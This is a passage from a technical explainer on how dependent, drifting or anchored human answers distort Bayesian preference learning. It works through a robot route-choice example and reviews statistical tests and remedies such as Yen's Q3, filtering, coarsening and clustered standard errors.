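where P is the probability of choosing the better option when β is 1. At a reward difference of 1.5 this is 0.34, and at 0.2 it is 0.01. A late question with the smaller difference is therefore about 34 times less informative about whether the customer has become noisier. A partial remedy is to draw every fourth question at random, so that every stage of the session includes some questions that don't depend on earlier answers.

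### Simulated people who change during the session

Keswani and colleagues used simulations to compare active querying with random questions when preferences change partway through. Each simulated person had a random weight between −1 and 1 for every feature and answered up to 50 comparisons. The researchers averaged results over 50 people for each setting and measured accuracy as the share of 1,000 new comparisons on which the fitted weights matched the person's answer.

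They tested two active methods. One fits a boundary between the comparisons on which the person chose the first option and those on which they chose the second, then asks the question closest to that boundary. The Bayesian method keeps a distribution over possible preferences and asks the question whose answer should reduce its uncertainty most. Both beat random questions before the change. Afterwards, the results depended on the kind of change and the number of features:

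| Change | With 5 features | With 10 features |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps only the most important feature | After a change at question 10, the Bayesian method overtakes random questions within 10 more | After a change at question 20 or 30, both active methods do about as well as random questions or worse |
| Keeps one feature chosen at random | Bayesian method recovers well from an early change, after a larger initial drop | Much slower recovery |
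| Goes from one feature to all of them | Similar pattern | Similar pattern |
| Gets entirely new weights | Bayesian method overtakes random questions within 20 more | Both active methods do about as well as random questions or worse |

All three methods fitted their weights to every answer so far, so when a preference changed at question 30, about 60% of the answers collected by the end of the session still reflected the old preference.

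The researchers scored accuracy after the change against the new behaviour, which makes sense if the person has adopted new values. But a person who considers only one feature to save effort may care about the others as much as before. In that case, a program whose accuracy recovers has learned the shortcut instead of the person's weights.

The simulated people also changed at a set point, regardless of what the program had asked. The simulations therefore cover drift and fatigue better than anchoring, where the questions cause the change. If the program's questions can also change how the person answers, its early errors could do more harm than these results suggest.

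Noisy choices alone were less of a problem for the Bayesian method, which did better than random questions after only 20 comparisons at one high noise level. But active querying lost much of its advantage when people used many features that weren't available to the program, or combined features in ways its model didn't allow.

### How the choice of questions affects people

*In Automation We Trust* (Iuzzolino, Umada et al., 2020) tested whether the choice of questions changes how people later judge a program. The 605 participants checked the program's labels on 25 pictures of dogs, supposedly to train it, and then evaluated its labels on 25 more. The program was simulated from earlier human answers and did not learn from the participants, so differences between the groups had to come from the training pictures.

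| Training pictures | Labels changed in the evaluation | Trust in the program, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| All high confidence | 11% | 5.89 |
| Random mix | 17% | 5.68 |
| Mix, from low to high confidence | 18% | 5.62 |
| Mix, from high to low confidence | 17% | 5.51 |
| All low confidence | 22% | 5.23 |

Active querying usually asks about the cases a program is least sure of, as in the last row. In the study, people who had seen only such cases overruled the program twice as often as people who had seen only easy ones. The study measured trust in a classifier, not preferences, but a preference learner's questions could have a similar effect. For example, a customer who sees only close choices might conclude that the routes hardly differ.

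The evidence for anchoring is weaker. Iuzzolino and colleagues suggest that a confident start anchored people's impressions, because the high-to-low group trusted the program more than the all-low group. But those groups saw different pictures. In the fair comparison, between the two ordered mixes, the group with the confident start reported slightly less trust.

Even that small difference is uncertain. The analysis seems to have counted about 15,000 ratings as separate observations, although only 605 people gave them. If ratings from the same person have a correlation of 0.3, the standard errors should be nearly three times as large. The gap between the all-high and all-low groups would remain clearly significant after this correction, but the gap of 0.11 between the two ordered mixes would be less than one standard error.

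Li and colleagues found no sign that adaptive questions changed people's preferences. A language model spent up to five minutes asking participants which articles they would read, when stealing bread is acceptable, or which email addresses are valid, often building on their previous answers. Participants then answered test questions, and the share who said "yes" to each one was about the same as among people who had only written a description of their preferences.

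This is evidence against large shifts in one direction. But each combination of topic and method had only 20 to 30 participants, so for a single test question the difference in answers between 25 people and the 75 from the three adaptive methods has a standard error of up to 12 percentage points. The comparison would also fail to detect questions that push half the participants towards "yes" and half towards "no".

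### Tests on one person's answers

The repeated questions allow the simplest test. For each distance k, count how often two answers to the same question agree:

A(k) = pairs of answers k questions apart that agree / all pairs k questions apart

If a customer says "quiet" with probability 0.7 and answers independently, A(k) is 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58 for every k. In the table, when a customer has a fading state, answers k questions apart have a correlation of 0.9ᵏ. The last customer is either alert or tired for a whole session, as in the earlier example.

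| Customer | 3 questions apart | 10 questions apart | Next session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent answers | 58% | 58% | 58% |
| State that fades gradually | 89% | 73% | 58% |
| Alert or tired for a whole session | 66% | 66% | 58% |

An anchor that lasts from one session to the next would go undetected, because agreement would be the same at every distance. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that differences in interpretation can also go undetected. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, both can be perfectly consistent while answering different questions.

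Small differences in agreement also take a lot of data to detect. An 80% chance of detecting a difference between 66% and 58% agreement requires about 570 pairs within sessions and another 570 between sessions.

When questions differ, one can instead test whether the previous answer helps predict the present one beyond what the fitted model predicts. Let pₜ be the model's probability of "quiet" at question t, and let aₜ be 1 for "quiet" and 0 for "fast". The residual is the part of the answer that the model doesn't explain:

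eₜ = aₜ − pₜ

The test then fits

log odds of "quiet" at question t = log odds of pₜ + c × eₜ₋₁

and checks whether c differs from zero. A customer who repeats their last answer half the time has c of about 2.4 at a base rate of 0.7. Someone who balances their answers has a negative c. The regression should also include the previous question's features and the position in the session, so that c doesn't pick up a contrast effect or a general drift.

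To look for drift directly, fit the weights separately to the early and late halves and compare them:

z = (late estimate − early estimate) / √(SE²late + SE²early)

where SE is the standard error of each estimate. Values beyond ±1.96 should occur 5% of the time if nothing has changed, provided that both halves contain similar questions. But the usual standard errors assume independence. For a customer who repeats half their answers they are too small by a factor of 1.73, so in a long series the test reports a change about 26% of the time even though the preference is fixed. One should therefore test for dependence between neighbouring answers before interpreting a difference between the halves.

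### A worked example with 20 answers

Shuffling gives a reference distribution without a formula for the standard error. Suppose a customer answers 20 equally difficult route questions as follows:

QQQQQQFFFQQQQFFFQQQQ

There are 14 "quiet" answers, 6 "fast" ones and only four changes. If the answers are independent and "quiet" is equally likely each time, every ordering of these 14 and 6 answers is equally probable. The test proceeds as follows:

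1. Count the changes in the real series.
2. Shuffle the answers many times and count the changes in each shuffled series.
3. Calculate p = (1 + number of shuffles with as few changes or fewer) / (1 + number of shuffles).

The exact p-value is 0.017, since 670 of the 38,760 possible orderings have four changes or fewer. The average ordering has 8.4 changes. If unusually many changes would also have counted as evidence of dependence, p should be roughly doubled, to 0.035.

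The low p-value doesn't identify the cause. The customer may have repeated answers out of habit, or may have been in two different moods. If the questions differ in difficulty, shuffling the raw answers is wrong, because a run of "quiet" answers may reflect a run of questions that favour the quiet route. In that case, one can instead simulate many series of independent answers from the fitted model, refit the model to each, and compare the original test statistic with those from the simulated series.

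The dependence in this example is strong, and 20 answers are usually too few to detect weaker dependence. The next table assumes a customer who chooses each route half the time, and a test that flags dependence when there are five or fewer changes in 20 answers, or 40 or fewer in 100.

| Probability of repeating the last answer | Detected in 20 answers | Detected in 100 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarm) | 3% | 4% |
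| 0.2 | 16% | 58% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 89% |
| 0.5 | 67% | over 99% |

At a repetition probability of 0.2, the effective number of answers is a third lower than the actual number, but the test fails to detect the dependence five times out of six. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 150 answers. Test results from a short session should therefore include how large a dependence the test could have detected, because the posterior can be much too narrow even when a test on 20 answers finds "no significant dependence".

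### Differences between people that look like dependence

Pooling many customers' answers makes the tests far more sensitive, but it introduces the most common false alarm, in which independent answers look dependent. Suppose half of 100 customers say "quiet" with probability 0.7 and half with probability 0.3, and each customer's answers don't depend on their earlier ones. In the pooled data, "quiet" will still follow 58% of "quiet" answers and 42% of "fast" answers.

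Neighbouring answers are correlated because each one indicates which kind of customer is answering, not because one influences the next. With 20 answers from each customer, there are 1,900 neighbouring pairs, and the correlation of 0.16 is about seven standard errors from zero. More data would make the correlation more statistically significant, and so easier to mistake for influence.

Comparing answers that are further apart helps distinguish a difference in weights from a habit of repeating the last answer. The correlation caused by different weights is 0.16 whether two answers are one question apart or ten, while the correlation caused by repetition would fade with distance. But a hidden state that lasts all session also produces a constant correlation, so separating it from a difference in weights requires a second session.

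Fitting each person separately removes the false alarm but creates a smaller error in the opposite direction. If the program estimates a customer's rate of "quiet" from the same n answers, the residuals add up to zero, so negative residuals must offset the positive ones. The average correlation between two residuals is therefore −1/(n − 1). This is −0.05 with 20 answers but −0.25 with five, which is enough to hide a real tendency to repeat answers or make a customer seem to balance them.

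Shuffling within each person solves both problems. Every customer keeps their own share of "quiet" answers, and the shuffled series have the same negative bias as the real one. Shuffling answers between customers would bring back the false alarm. The analyst then adds up the changes over all customers and compares the total with the totals from the shuffled data. With 30 customers and 20 answers each, this test would almost always detect a repetition probability of 0.2.

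Random order offers another check when the questions differ. If everyone answers two questions about bedroom windows in a row, their answers will be correlated simply because some people care more about windows. With a random order, the same two questions are neighbours for some people and far apart for others. For questions i and j, compare

Dᵢⱼ = correlation when i and j are neighbours − correlation when they are far apart

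Differences in weights contribute equally to both terms and cancel, so a positive D suggests that one answer influenced the other, or that a short-lived state affected both. Random order makes this comparison possible, but it does not remove the false alarm by itself, since pooled answers remain correlated in any order.

An even cleaner test uses the previous question instead of the previous answer. A random half of the customers first get a question to which almost everyone says "quiet", and the others get one to which almost everyone says "fast". The two groups have the same weights on average, so any difference in their next answers beyond chance must come from the first question or their answers to it.

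### Correlated residuals and Yen's Q3

Educational testing has a standard check for local independence, its name for conditional independence. Once the fitted model has accounted for a pupil's ability, the remaining errors on different questions should be nearly uncorrelated. In 1984, Wendy Yen proposed measuring this with a statistic called Q3. For person v and question i, the residual is

dᵥᵢ = answer − answer expected from the person's estimated ability

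and Q3 for questions i and j is the correlation between dᵥᵢ and dᵥⱼ over all the people v. In preference learning, the person's estimated reward weights take the place of ability. Unlike the tests above, Q3 compares questions across people, so it needs many people who answered both questions.

A high Q3 may mean that one answer depends on another. *Critical Values for Yen's Q3* (Christensen, Makransky and Horton, 2017) gives the example that someone who can easily walk several miles can also walk one. But if two questions about routes both involve night deliveries and the model has no weight for night, their residuals will also be correlated, however far apart the questions are in the session. D can help distinguish these cases.

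Q3 has a negative bias, like the residuals of a single person. With n questions, its expected value under local independence is about −1/(n − 1), so it should not be compared with zero. Researchers have nevertheless used fixed cut-offs from 0.1 to 0.7. Christensen and colleagues simulated answers without dependence for 204 combinations of sample size, test length and other conditions, with 10,000 data sets per combination. The largest Q3 that chance alone would produce depended on the number of people and questions, so no single cut-off suited every case.

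They recommend comparing the largest Q3 with the average over all pairs of questions. Within the range they simulated, a value more than 0.2 above the average suggests dependence, and independent questions are unlikely to produce a value more than 0.3 above it. Simulating data from the fitted model gives a threshold for a specific dataset, though they prefer tests whose distribution under independence is already known.

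Their example uses teachers' ratings of 566 Danish schoolchildren on nine questions about hyperactivity and impulsivity. The average Q3 was −0.12, close to the expected −1/8. The largest was 0.34, between blurting out answers and having difficulty waiting for a turn. In simulated data without dependence, the largest of the 36 values exceeded 0.19 only 5% of the time, so chance is unlikely to explain the 0.34.

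If the researchers had chosen a single pair in advance, the 5% threshold would have been only about 0.06, because one pair has fewer chances to produce a high value than 36 pairs do. Running several different tests also raises the chance of a false alarm. Five independent tests at the 5% level give at least one false alarm 23% of the time, so it is better to choose the main test before looking at the answers.

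The choice of baseline can change the conclusion. *Examining Clinical Opinion and Experience Regarding Utilization of Plain Radiography*, a survey of chiropractors about spinal X-rays, reports Q3 values from −0.37 to 0.26 and treats them as compatible with local independence. But if the average Q3 value was negative, as one would expect, the highest was more than 0.2 above it and deserved a closer look.

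Active querying makes Q3 hard to use because people answer different questions. If 200 people each answer 10 questions out of 100, fewer than two people on average will have answered both questions in a given pair. *Detecting Local Item Dependence*, a thesis, uses simulations to study Q3 in adaptive tests with more than two possible answers per question, and reports no earlier published work on this case. A preference learner can avoid much of the difficulty by asking everyone the same five questions, placed at random positions among those it chooses for each person. All 200 people then answer both questions in each of the ten pairs that these five form.

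## Fitting a model that allows for dependence

When a customer's answers are dependent, a program can model the dependence in the likelihood, or keep the simple product and widen the posterior. In the first approach, the probability of an answer must depend on something besides θ and the current question. The table lists common ways to do this in the route example. Lₜ is β times the difference in reward between the quiet and the fast route at question t, and aₜ₋₁ is 1 if the previous answer was "quiet" and −1 if it was "fast".

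| Model | Log odds of "quiet" at question t | Suits | Fails when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous answer | Lₜ + c × aₜ₋₁ | Repeating and balancing | The series is short, or the influence lasts longer than one question |
| Position | Lₜ × exp(−k(t − 1)) | Tiredness on a shared schedule | People tire at different rates, or everyone gets the same order |
| Personal quirk | Lₜ + u, with one u per person or session | Steady habits | The questions are so alike that u looks like a weight |
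| Hidden state | Lₜ + sₜ, where sₜ changes slowly | Moods that come and go | The state lasts all session |
| Drifting weights | Lₜ, calculated from weights θₜ that change slowly | Changing tastes | The customer is only tired or lazy |

The most demanding models score the whole series at once, as Hoegerman and Losey do for corrections, which takes much more computation.

### Terms for the previous answer and for position

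A term for the previous answer adds one number, c, which is positive for customers who repeat themselves and negative for those who balance. Fründ, Wichmann and Macke (2014), in *Quantifying the effect of intertrial dependence on perceptual decisions*, built a longer version for psychophysical experiments:

log odds of a response = bias + Σₖ ωₖhₖ + s × stimulus strength

The hₖ are the last seven responses and the last seven correct answers, and ωₖ measures how strongly each one affects the present response. To avoid fitting 14 separate numbers, the researchers let the influence fade in a few fixed patterns for responses and answers further back, which leaves six numbers to fit. The full model also allows for random lapses.

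They applied it to 187,051 trials from 22 people in four experiments on sight and hearing. All the data had passed the usual checks for learning and fatigue, but history still had a significant effect on 19 of the 22 people. On average, a series of 500 responses was 77 times as probable under the model as under one with independent trials. On difficult trials, the model predicted 65.5% of the responses correctly, compared with 64.8% from the stimulus alone and 56.5% from history alone.

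Correcting for history nevertheless lowered the estimated thresholds by only 3%. History pushes some responses one way and some the other, and most of these errors cancel, leaving a slightly flatter curve. Fründ and colleagues calculate that the slope falls by about 0.2 times the variance of the history term, so a standard deviation of 0.5 in log odds lowers it by about 5%. In preference learning the slope corresponds to β, so the weights would be about 5% too small, with their ratios unchanged.

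The errors cancel because these experiments presented the stimuli in random order, so history was almost unrelated to the present stimulus. Active querying links the two. If a program responds to each "quiet" by offering a quiet route with a longer delay, a customer who tends to repeat answers will accept long delays out of habit, and the program will underestimate how much they dislike delay.

The direction of the effect also varied, with people tending to switch their answer in one visual experiment and to repeat it in the listening experiment. A program should therefore estimate the sign of c instead of assuming that people repeat themselves. But each of these observers gave at least 2,448 responses, and 20 responses from a customer are too few to estimate six extra numbers. With so few, one can fit c alone, using a prior centred on zero or on the average c of earlier customers. Fitting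 c alone captures only part of the effect, since the previous trial accounted for 56% of history's contribution.

Even a perfect fit can leave the weights uncertain. The customer in the earlier example repeats the last answer half the time and otherwise says "quiet" with probability 0.7, so their log odds of "quiet" are 1.73 after a "quiet" and −0.62 after a "fast". The model in the table reproduces both numbers exactly with L = 0.56 and c = 1.18, but when the customer doesn't repeat an answer, the log odds are 0.85. The right value is 0.85 if an earlier answer replaces thinking, and 0.56 if the customer thinks afresh each time and the earlier answer adds a push.

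After the first answer, the two models give every series the same probability, so asking the same question more often cannot distinguish them. They differ only on the first answer, which is "quiet" 70% of the time in one model and 64% in the other. Detecting that difference reliably would require the first answers of more than 400 such customers.

Position terms are easier to interpret. With k = 0.05 in the table's formula, β at the twentieth question is 39% of its value at the first. If tired customers change the rule they use as well as becoming noisier, each feature needs its own k. Fitting such a model requires a random order of questions and far more data than one customer's answers provide.

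### An unknown repetition rate

Calculations that assume a known repetition rate ignore uncertainty about that rate. Suppose the program assigns equal probability to a customer never repeating an answer out of habit and to a customer doing so half the time. With two kinds of preference, there are four kinds of customer, each with a prior probability of 25%. The program calculates the likelihood of the whole series of answers for each kind. The table gives these likelihoods in thousandths for two series, each with seven "quiet" answers and three "fast" ones.

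| Customer | QQQQQQQFFF | QFQQFQQFQQ |
|---|---|---|
| Cares more about quiet, answers afresh | 2.22 | 2.22 |
| Cares more about quiet, repeats half the time | 16.73 | 0.06 |
| Cares more about speed, answers afresh | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Cares more about speed, repeats half the time | 5.72 | 0.01 |

For the first series, the two kinds of customer who repeat themselves have a total of 22.45 and the other two have 2.30, so the data favour repetition by about 10 to 1. The two kinds who care more about quiet have 18.95 of the overall 24.75, which gives a posterior of 0.77. The second series favours independence by about 31 to 1, and its posterior is 0.96. If the program assumed independence, both posteriors would be 0.97.

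The program can estimate the preference without first establishing whether there is dependence. It averages over the possibilities, weighting each by its probability given the series. With only ten answers, the prior still matters. Lowering the prior probability of repetition from 50% to 10% raises the posterior for the first series from 0.77 to 0.85.

A short run of identical answers is weak evidence of repetition. Four "quiet" answers in a row favour repetition by only 2 to 1. They give a posterior probability of 0.88 that the customer prefers quiet, between the 0.97 for independent answers and the 0.84 for a customer known to repeat half the time. If the program allowed for stronger preferences, a customer who says "quiet" 95% of the time could explain the run just as well without any repetition. Telling a habit from a strong preference requires a series in which the answers change.

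### A constant quirk for each person

Some people depart from their best option in the same way every time. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, give the example of a person who walks to work by route A four days in a row although route B is shorter. If the reward is known and the model treats each day's choice as independent and noisily rational, the first four choices don't change its prediction for the fifth day, which is still route B.

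They propose that people make a noisily rational choice of a policy, a whole way of acting, and then stick to it:

P(π) ∝ exp(βJ(π))

Here π is the policy and J(π) is its expected total reward. Good policies are more probable than bad ones, but a person with a slightly bad policy will keep making the same mistake. Each action is evidence about the policy, so the prediction for the next action is an average over all policies, weighted by how well they explain the earlier actions.

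A parameter α sets how varied the policies are before the model accounts for reward, which affects how quickly the model learns a habit. Low values make it more likely that a person nearly always does the same thing. In a simplified case with two equally good routes and α = 0.2, the value Laidlaw and Dragan use, the probability of route A rises from 0.50 to 0.86 after one observed trip by that route and to 0.95 after four. With α = 5, four trips would raise it only to 0.64.

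With more than a few situations, there are far too many possible policies to list. The researchers train a neural network to produce policies from a random vector, so that each vector stands for one kind of person. Then they simulate thousands of these people and train a second network to predict a person's next action from that person's earlier actions.

They tested the predictions on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. The noisily rational model did no better than random guessing in any of the three kitchens. Given less than three minutes of a person's own play, the policy model did nearly as well as one trained to imitate recordings of other players.

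It is less clear that remembering a person's habits makes a program a better partner. In a further test with simulated human players, programs trained with the policy model as their partner did better than those trained with the noisily rational model. But programs that remembered their partner's earlier actions did about as well as programs that didn't. Laidlaw and Dragan suggest that programs with memory may be harder to train. The gain from using the policy model could also come from training with a varied set of partners.

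All these tests assume that the reward is known. The researchers expect their model to improve reward inference too, but leave this to future work. When the reward is unknown, the person who always takes route A might do so out of habit or because they like something about the route.

A simple quirk model shows how much this costs. Give each customer a personal shift u in the log odds of "quiet", drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Given u, the answers are independent, so the likelihood is a product averaged over u:

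P(a₁, …, aₙ | θ) = ∫ P(u) × ∏ₜ P(aₜ | θ, u) du

Suppose a customer gives an unlimited number of answers and says "quiet" in 70% of them. They may care more about quiet and have no quirk, or care more about speed and have a quirk of 1.69. The first explanation is 4.2 times as probable, so the posterior probability that they care more about quiet stops at 0.81. To get past 0.81, the program has to ask questions on which the quirk and the preference would produce different answers. For instance, if the customer may be favouring the option on the left, swapping the two options is enough.

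### States and weights that drift

A mood or a taste may also change during the session. The program then has to keep a distribution over the present state and revise it after every answer, which is called filtering. Suppose the customer's preference can switch between "quiet matters more" and "speed matters more", with probability 0.1 between one question and the next. The steps are:

1. Start with a probability of 0.5 that quiet matters more at the first question.
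2. After each answer, multiply the odds by 7/3 for "quiet" or by 3/7 for "fast".
3. Before the next question, allow for a switch by changing the probability p to 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p).
4. Go back to step 2 with the next answer.

The first "quiet" raises the probability to 0.70, the possible switch lowers it to 0.66, and a second "quiet" raises it to 0.82. For the series QQQQQQQFFF, the probabilities after each answer include these:

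| Question | 1 | 2 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | quiet | quiet | quiet | fast | fast | fast |
| Probability that quiet matters more now | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.26 |

Later answers are also evidence about earlier states. A second pass backwards through the series, called smoothing, lowers the probability that quiet mattered more at question 7 from 0.92 to 0.75. Smoothing is useful for learning what the customer preferred at the start, but a robot choosing today's route needs only the filter.

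The same ten answers give 0.97 if they are independent, 0.75 if the customer repeats half of them, and 0.26 if the preference can switch. The data help somewhat in choosing among these models. The likelihood of the drift model is the product of the filter's predicted probabilities for the observed answers, which is 0.0022. The likelihood of the repetition model is about five times as high, and that of the independence model about half as high. With equal priors on the three models, repetition would have a probability of 0.77. The choice is therefore far from settled, and the drift model, the closest competitor, recommends the opposite route.

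With continuous weights, the third step adds a random change:

θₜ = θₜ₋₁ + noise with variance q

Before each question the posterior spreads out, and the answer then narrows it again. If q is zero, this is the ordinary model with fixed weights, and the larger q is, the sooner old answers stop affecting the posterior. For measurements with normal noise, the Kalman filter computes the posterior with a few formulas. For choices between options, a program can keep a thousand candidate weights, move each one at random, then copy those that predicted the answer well and drop the rest.

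If a mood drifts but the weights stay fixed, the program runs one filter over moods for each candidate θ, and the product of the filter's predicted probabilities is the likelihood of that θ. Giles and Chan's method for learners has the same structure, but their program can calculate what each simulated learner knows, so it needs no distribution over that knowledge. If nobody can say how the person changes, an alternative is to assume the weaker no-regret condition that Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied in 2026.

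Discounting is a simpler substitute for filtering. The program raises the likelihood of each answer to a power that shrinks as the answer gets older, such as 0.8 for the previous answer and 0.64 for the one before that. In the example this gives 0.41, which is between the results for a fixed preference and for one that can switch. Discounting needs no model of how the preference changes, but someone still has to choose how fast old answers lose weight.

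### Widening the posterior without a model

When nobody knows what kind of dependence to expect, one can make the program less sure of itself. The simplest way is to raise the whole likelihood to a power η between 0 and 1:

P(θ | answers) ∝ P(θ) × P(answers | θ)^η

At η = 1 this is Bayes' theorem, and at η = 0 the answers have no effect. A natural choice for η is the effective number of answers divided by the actual number. For ten answers with a fading correlation of 0.5, this gives η = 0.38, and the posterior after seven "quiet" answers and three "fast" ones is then 0.79. For a customer who repeats half their answers, the correct posteriors were 0.75 and 0.84, depending on the order of the answers. Using a power cannot reproduce this difference, because it gives the same posterior for every order.

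Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian Inference via Coarsening*, reach a similar formula from another direction. They suppose that the observed data are a slightly corrupted version of data that fit the model. Instead of requiring the model to produce exactly the observed data, they require it only to produce something close. The result is approximately a posterior with

η = α/(α + n)

where a smaller α allows for more corruption. The n answers then count as nα/(n + α), which never exceeds α. With α = 10, a hundred answers count as 9.1 and a thousand as 9.9. These are nearly the effective numbers for answers that all share a correlation of 0.1, so coarsening is a reasonable repair for a state that lasts a whole session, even though the method was not designed for one.

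Their example tests whether a coin is fair when recording errors have changed the recorded rate of heads from 0.50 to 0.51. With enough tosses, the ordinary posterior rejects fairness. The coarsened posterior, with α = 1,250 to allow for errors of about 0.02, still favours fairness however many tosses there are, but rejects it when the recorded rate is 0.56. The drawback, Miller and Dunson say, is that the coarsened posterior is wider than necessary when the model is more accurate than feared.

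One could also choose η from the data. Grünwald and van Ommen do this in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) with a method called SafeBayes, which compares values of η by how well the resulting posteriors predict new observations from earlier ones. They tested it on data where some observations had large noise and others had none, while the model assumed equal noise. The ordinary posterior favoured ever more complicated curves. SafeBayes avoided this, with an η of about 0.4 in one example.

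However, their observations were independent, and the method may not work for dependent answers. A mood that lasts all session makes a customer's next answer easier to predict from the earlier ones. A method that chooses η to predict the next answer well is therefore unlikely to lower it, even though the program is overconfident about the customer's preference on other days.

With many customers, the spread between them gives a direct measure of the uncertainty. For a single log odds, let gᵢ be the sum of customer i's residuals, each of which is the answer (1 for "quiet", 0 for "fast") minus its predicted probability p. The clustered standard error is

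SE = √(Σᵢ gᵢ²) / Σ p(1 − p)

where the second sum runs over all the answers. If a customer's errors mostly point in the same direction, gᵢ is large and the interval widens. Nothing in the formula describes how one answer affects another, but it does require different customers to be independent.

Suppose 30 customers give 20 answers each and say "quiet" 70% of the time, with a correlation of 0.1 between any two answers in the same session. The usual formula gives a 95% interval for the log odds from 0.67 to 1.02. The clustered formula gives about 0.55 to 1.15, which is 1.7 times as wide. With ten customers, the clustered standard error would be off by roughly a quarter. With one customer, the formula fails and gives a standard error of zero, because a single customer's residuals add up to zero at the best-fitting value.

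The sandwich covariance matrix generalises this correction to several weights at once. Müller (2013), in *Risk of Bayesian Inference in Misspecified Models, and the Sandwich Covariance Matrix*, shows that it is useful to Bayesians too. When the sample is large and the model is wrong, they generally make better decisions about the value on which the posterior concentrates if they replace the posterior with a normal distribution centred on the best-fitting value, with the sandwich covariance. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Risk of Predictive Distributions and Bayesian Model Comparison of Misspecified Models*, build on this result to study predictions and the choice between wrong models.

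### A wider interval in the wrong place

Müller's result concerns the pseudo-true value, the θ whose predictions come closest to the data. As *True and Pseudo-True Parameters* (2026) points out, statistical guarantees about that value leave open how it relates to the quantity one wanted to know. The anchored customer is a case where the two differ. Their true log odds of "quiet" are 0.4, but a hasty first answer lowers the log odds of all the later ones to −0.2. With 400 later answers and a flat prior, the program gets these results:

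| Method | Centre | 95% interval | Probability of the correct sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | −0.20 | −0.40 to 0.00 | 2% |
| Power of 1/4 | −0.20 | −0.59 to 0.19 | 16% |
| Coarsening that allows for an error of 0.15 in the rate | −0.20 | −1.06 to 0.66 | 32% |

None of the methods moves the centre. The last interval contains the true value only because its tolerance equals the anchor's actual effect, which lowered the rate of "quiet" from 0.60 to 0.45. (With a more informative prior, a low η does move the estimate, but towards the prior and not towards the truth.)

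Methods that estimate the interval's width from the data wouldn't help this customer. Given the anchor, the later answers are independent, so correcting for correlation between them doesn't change the interval. Clustering over many customers widens the interval if their anchors differ, because the customers then disagree more than chance would explain. If they all have the same anchor, the clustered interval is as narrow as the usual one and just as far from the true value.

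### What more answers cannot separate

To move the estimate, the program needs a term for the anchor:

log odds of "quiet" = w × windows avoided − m × extra minutes + b

If every question offers the same two routes, the answers determine only the sum of b and the customer's reward for the quiet route. Raising b by 0.6 and lowering that reward by the same amount leaves every probability unchanged, so both settings have the same likelihood.

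Three questions with suitably different minutes and windows are enough to find w, m and b, provided the anchor adds the same amount to each. But b contains everything constant across the questions. If the customer also likes the quiet street for its trees, and the program has no feature for trees, b includes that preference, and treating b as bias would remove it.

Some anchors act on the weights themselves. In the noise experiment of Ariely and colleagues, a higher first price raised the payment people asked for by about the same factor at every duration. The answers then depend on the weight of noise multiplied by the anchor's factor. Doubling one and halving the other leaves the answers unchanged, so asking about more durations doesn't help separate the two.

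Varying the anchor between people solves this. If the first question raises the log odds by 0.6 for a random half of customers and lowers them by 0.6 for the rest, the two groups settle at 1.0 and −0.2. The difference shows an anchoring effect, and the midpoint is the true 0.4, but only because the two anchors have equally strong effects. In the noise experiment, the midpoint between the two anchored groups was 50 cents, while people without an anchor asked for 44. A group with no suggested answer is therefore worth including, although its first question may still have some influence.

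One customer can have only one first question, so the program must estimate the likely size of the anchor from data on other people. Suppose earlier experiments suggest that b varies around zero with a standard deviation of 0.6, and that customers' true log odds vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. For the anchored customer, the 400 answers then give an estimate of −0.15 with a 95% interval from −1.16 to 0.87. The program assigns a probability of 39% to the correct sign, instead of 2%. Even a million answers would hardly narrow the interval, because they would only give a more exact estimate of the sum of preference and anchor.

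This is a disappointing result for 400 answers, but it shows that the program would learn more from a second session with a different starting point than from another 400 answers in the first.

### When to keep the independence assumption

A model of dependence is only useful if it is roughly right. If a customer with a fixed preference answers independently and produces QQQQQQQFFF, the correct posterior is 0.97. A program that wrongly assumes repetition gets 0.75 and asks a few more questions, but one that wrongly assumes drift gets 0.26 and sends the robot down the wrong street. The program with the drift model could also never be more than 92% sure, even after a hundred "quiet" answers, because it always allows for a recent switch. Giles and Chan showed with simulated demonstrations that assuming change where there is none can do as much harm as ignoring real change.

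Short sessions also contain too little information to fit the dependence. If neighbouring answers have a true correlation of 0.5, an estimate from 20 answers has a standard error of about 0.19, so the effective number of answers calculated from a typical estimate could be anywhere from 4 to 11. A correction based on such an estimate may add more error than it removes. A fixed η chosen in advance, or a c taken from earlier customers, would be steadier.

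There is also some evidence that a simple model with the right amount of noise works well despite human error. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards from Multiple Feedback Types*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) asked simulated and real people to give feedback for known rewards, and used it to estimate β. In the simulations, estimating β from only 20 pieces of this feedback made it possible to infer an unknown reward from noisy people much more accurately than with the usual assumption of β = 1. The fitted β helped even when the errors were systematic. They also found that setting β too high did much more harm than setting it too low.

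In the two-candidate route example, halving β has the same effect as raising the likelihood to the power 1/2, but this doesn't hold in general. If the weights can take any size and the prior is flat, a program with half the β doubles its estimates of the weights, along with their intervals. It is as overconfident as before about the ratios between weights, which determine the robot's route. A lower β makes the program more cautious only if the prior limits the size of the weights.

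The product is a sensible default when each person answers a few questions in random order and the estimate is an average over many people, as long as the intervals are clustered by person. It is also acceptable when allowing for dependence doesn't change the decision. For QFQQFQQFQQ, the posterior is 0.97 if the model assumes independence and 0.84 if it allows for repetition, and the robot takes the quiet route in both cases. The product is a poor default when one person answers a long series of similar questions, when the program stops once it reaches a fixed level of confidence, or when an early answer may have anchored the later ones.

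### Reporting the posterior

Readers can judge a posterior only if they know which assumptions produced it. A report should state:

- what the estimate refers to, such as the preference at the end of the session or an average over question orders;
- how many people answered, in how many sessions, and how many answers each person gave;
- how the program chose and ordered the questions, including the first one, and when it stopped;
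- the model of dependence, with the prior for any repetition rate, quirk or drift;
- the posterior under independence and under at least one plausible alternative, and whether the recommended decision changes;
- the effective number of answers, and how strong a dependence the tests could have detected;
- which influences the data could not separate from the weights, and how large they would have to be to reverse the decision.

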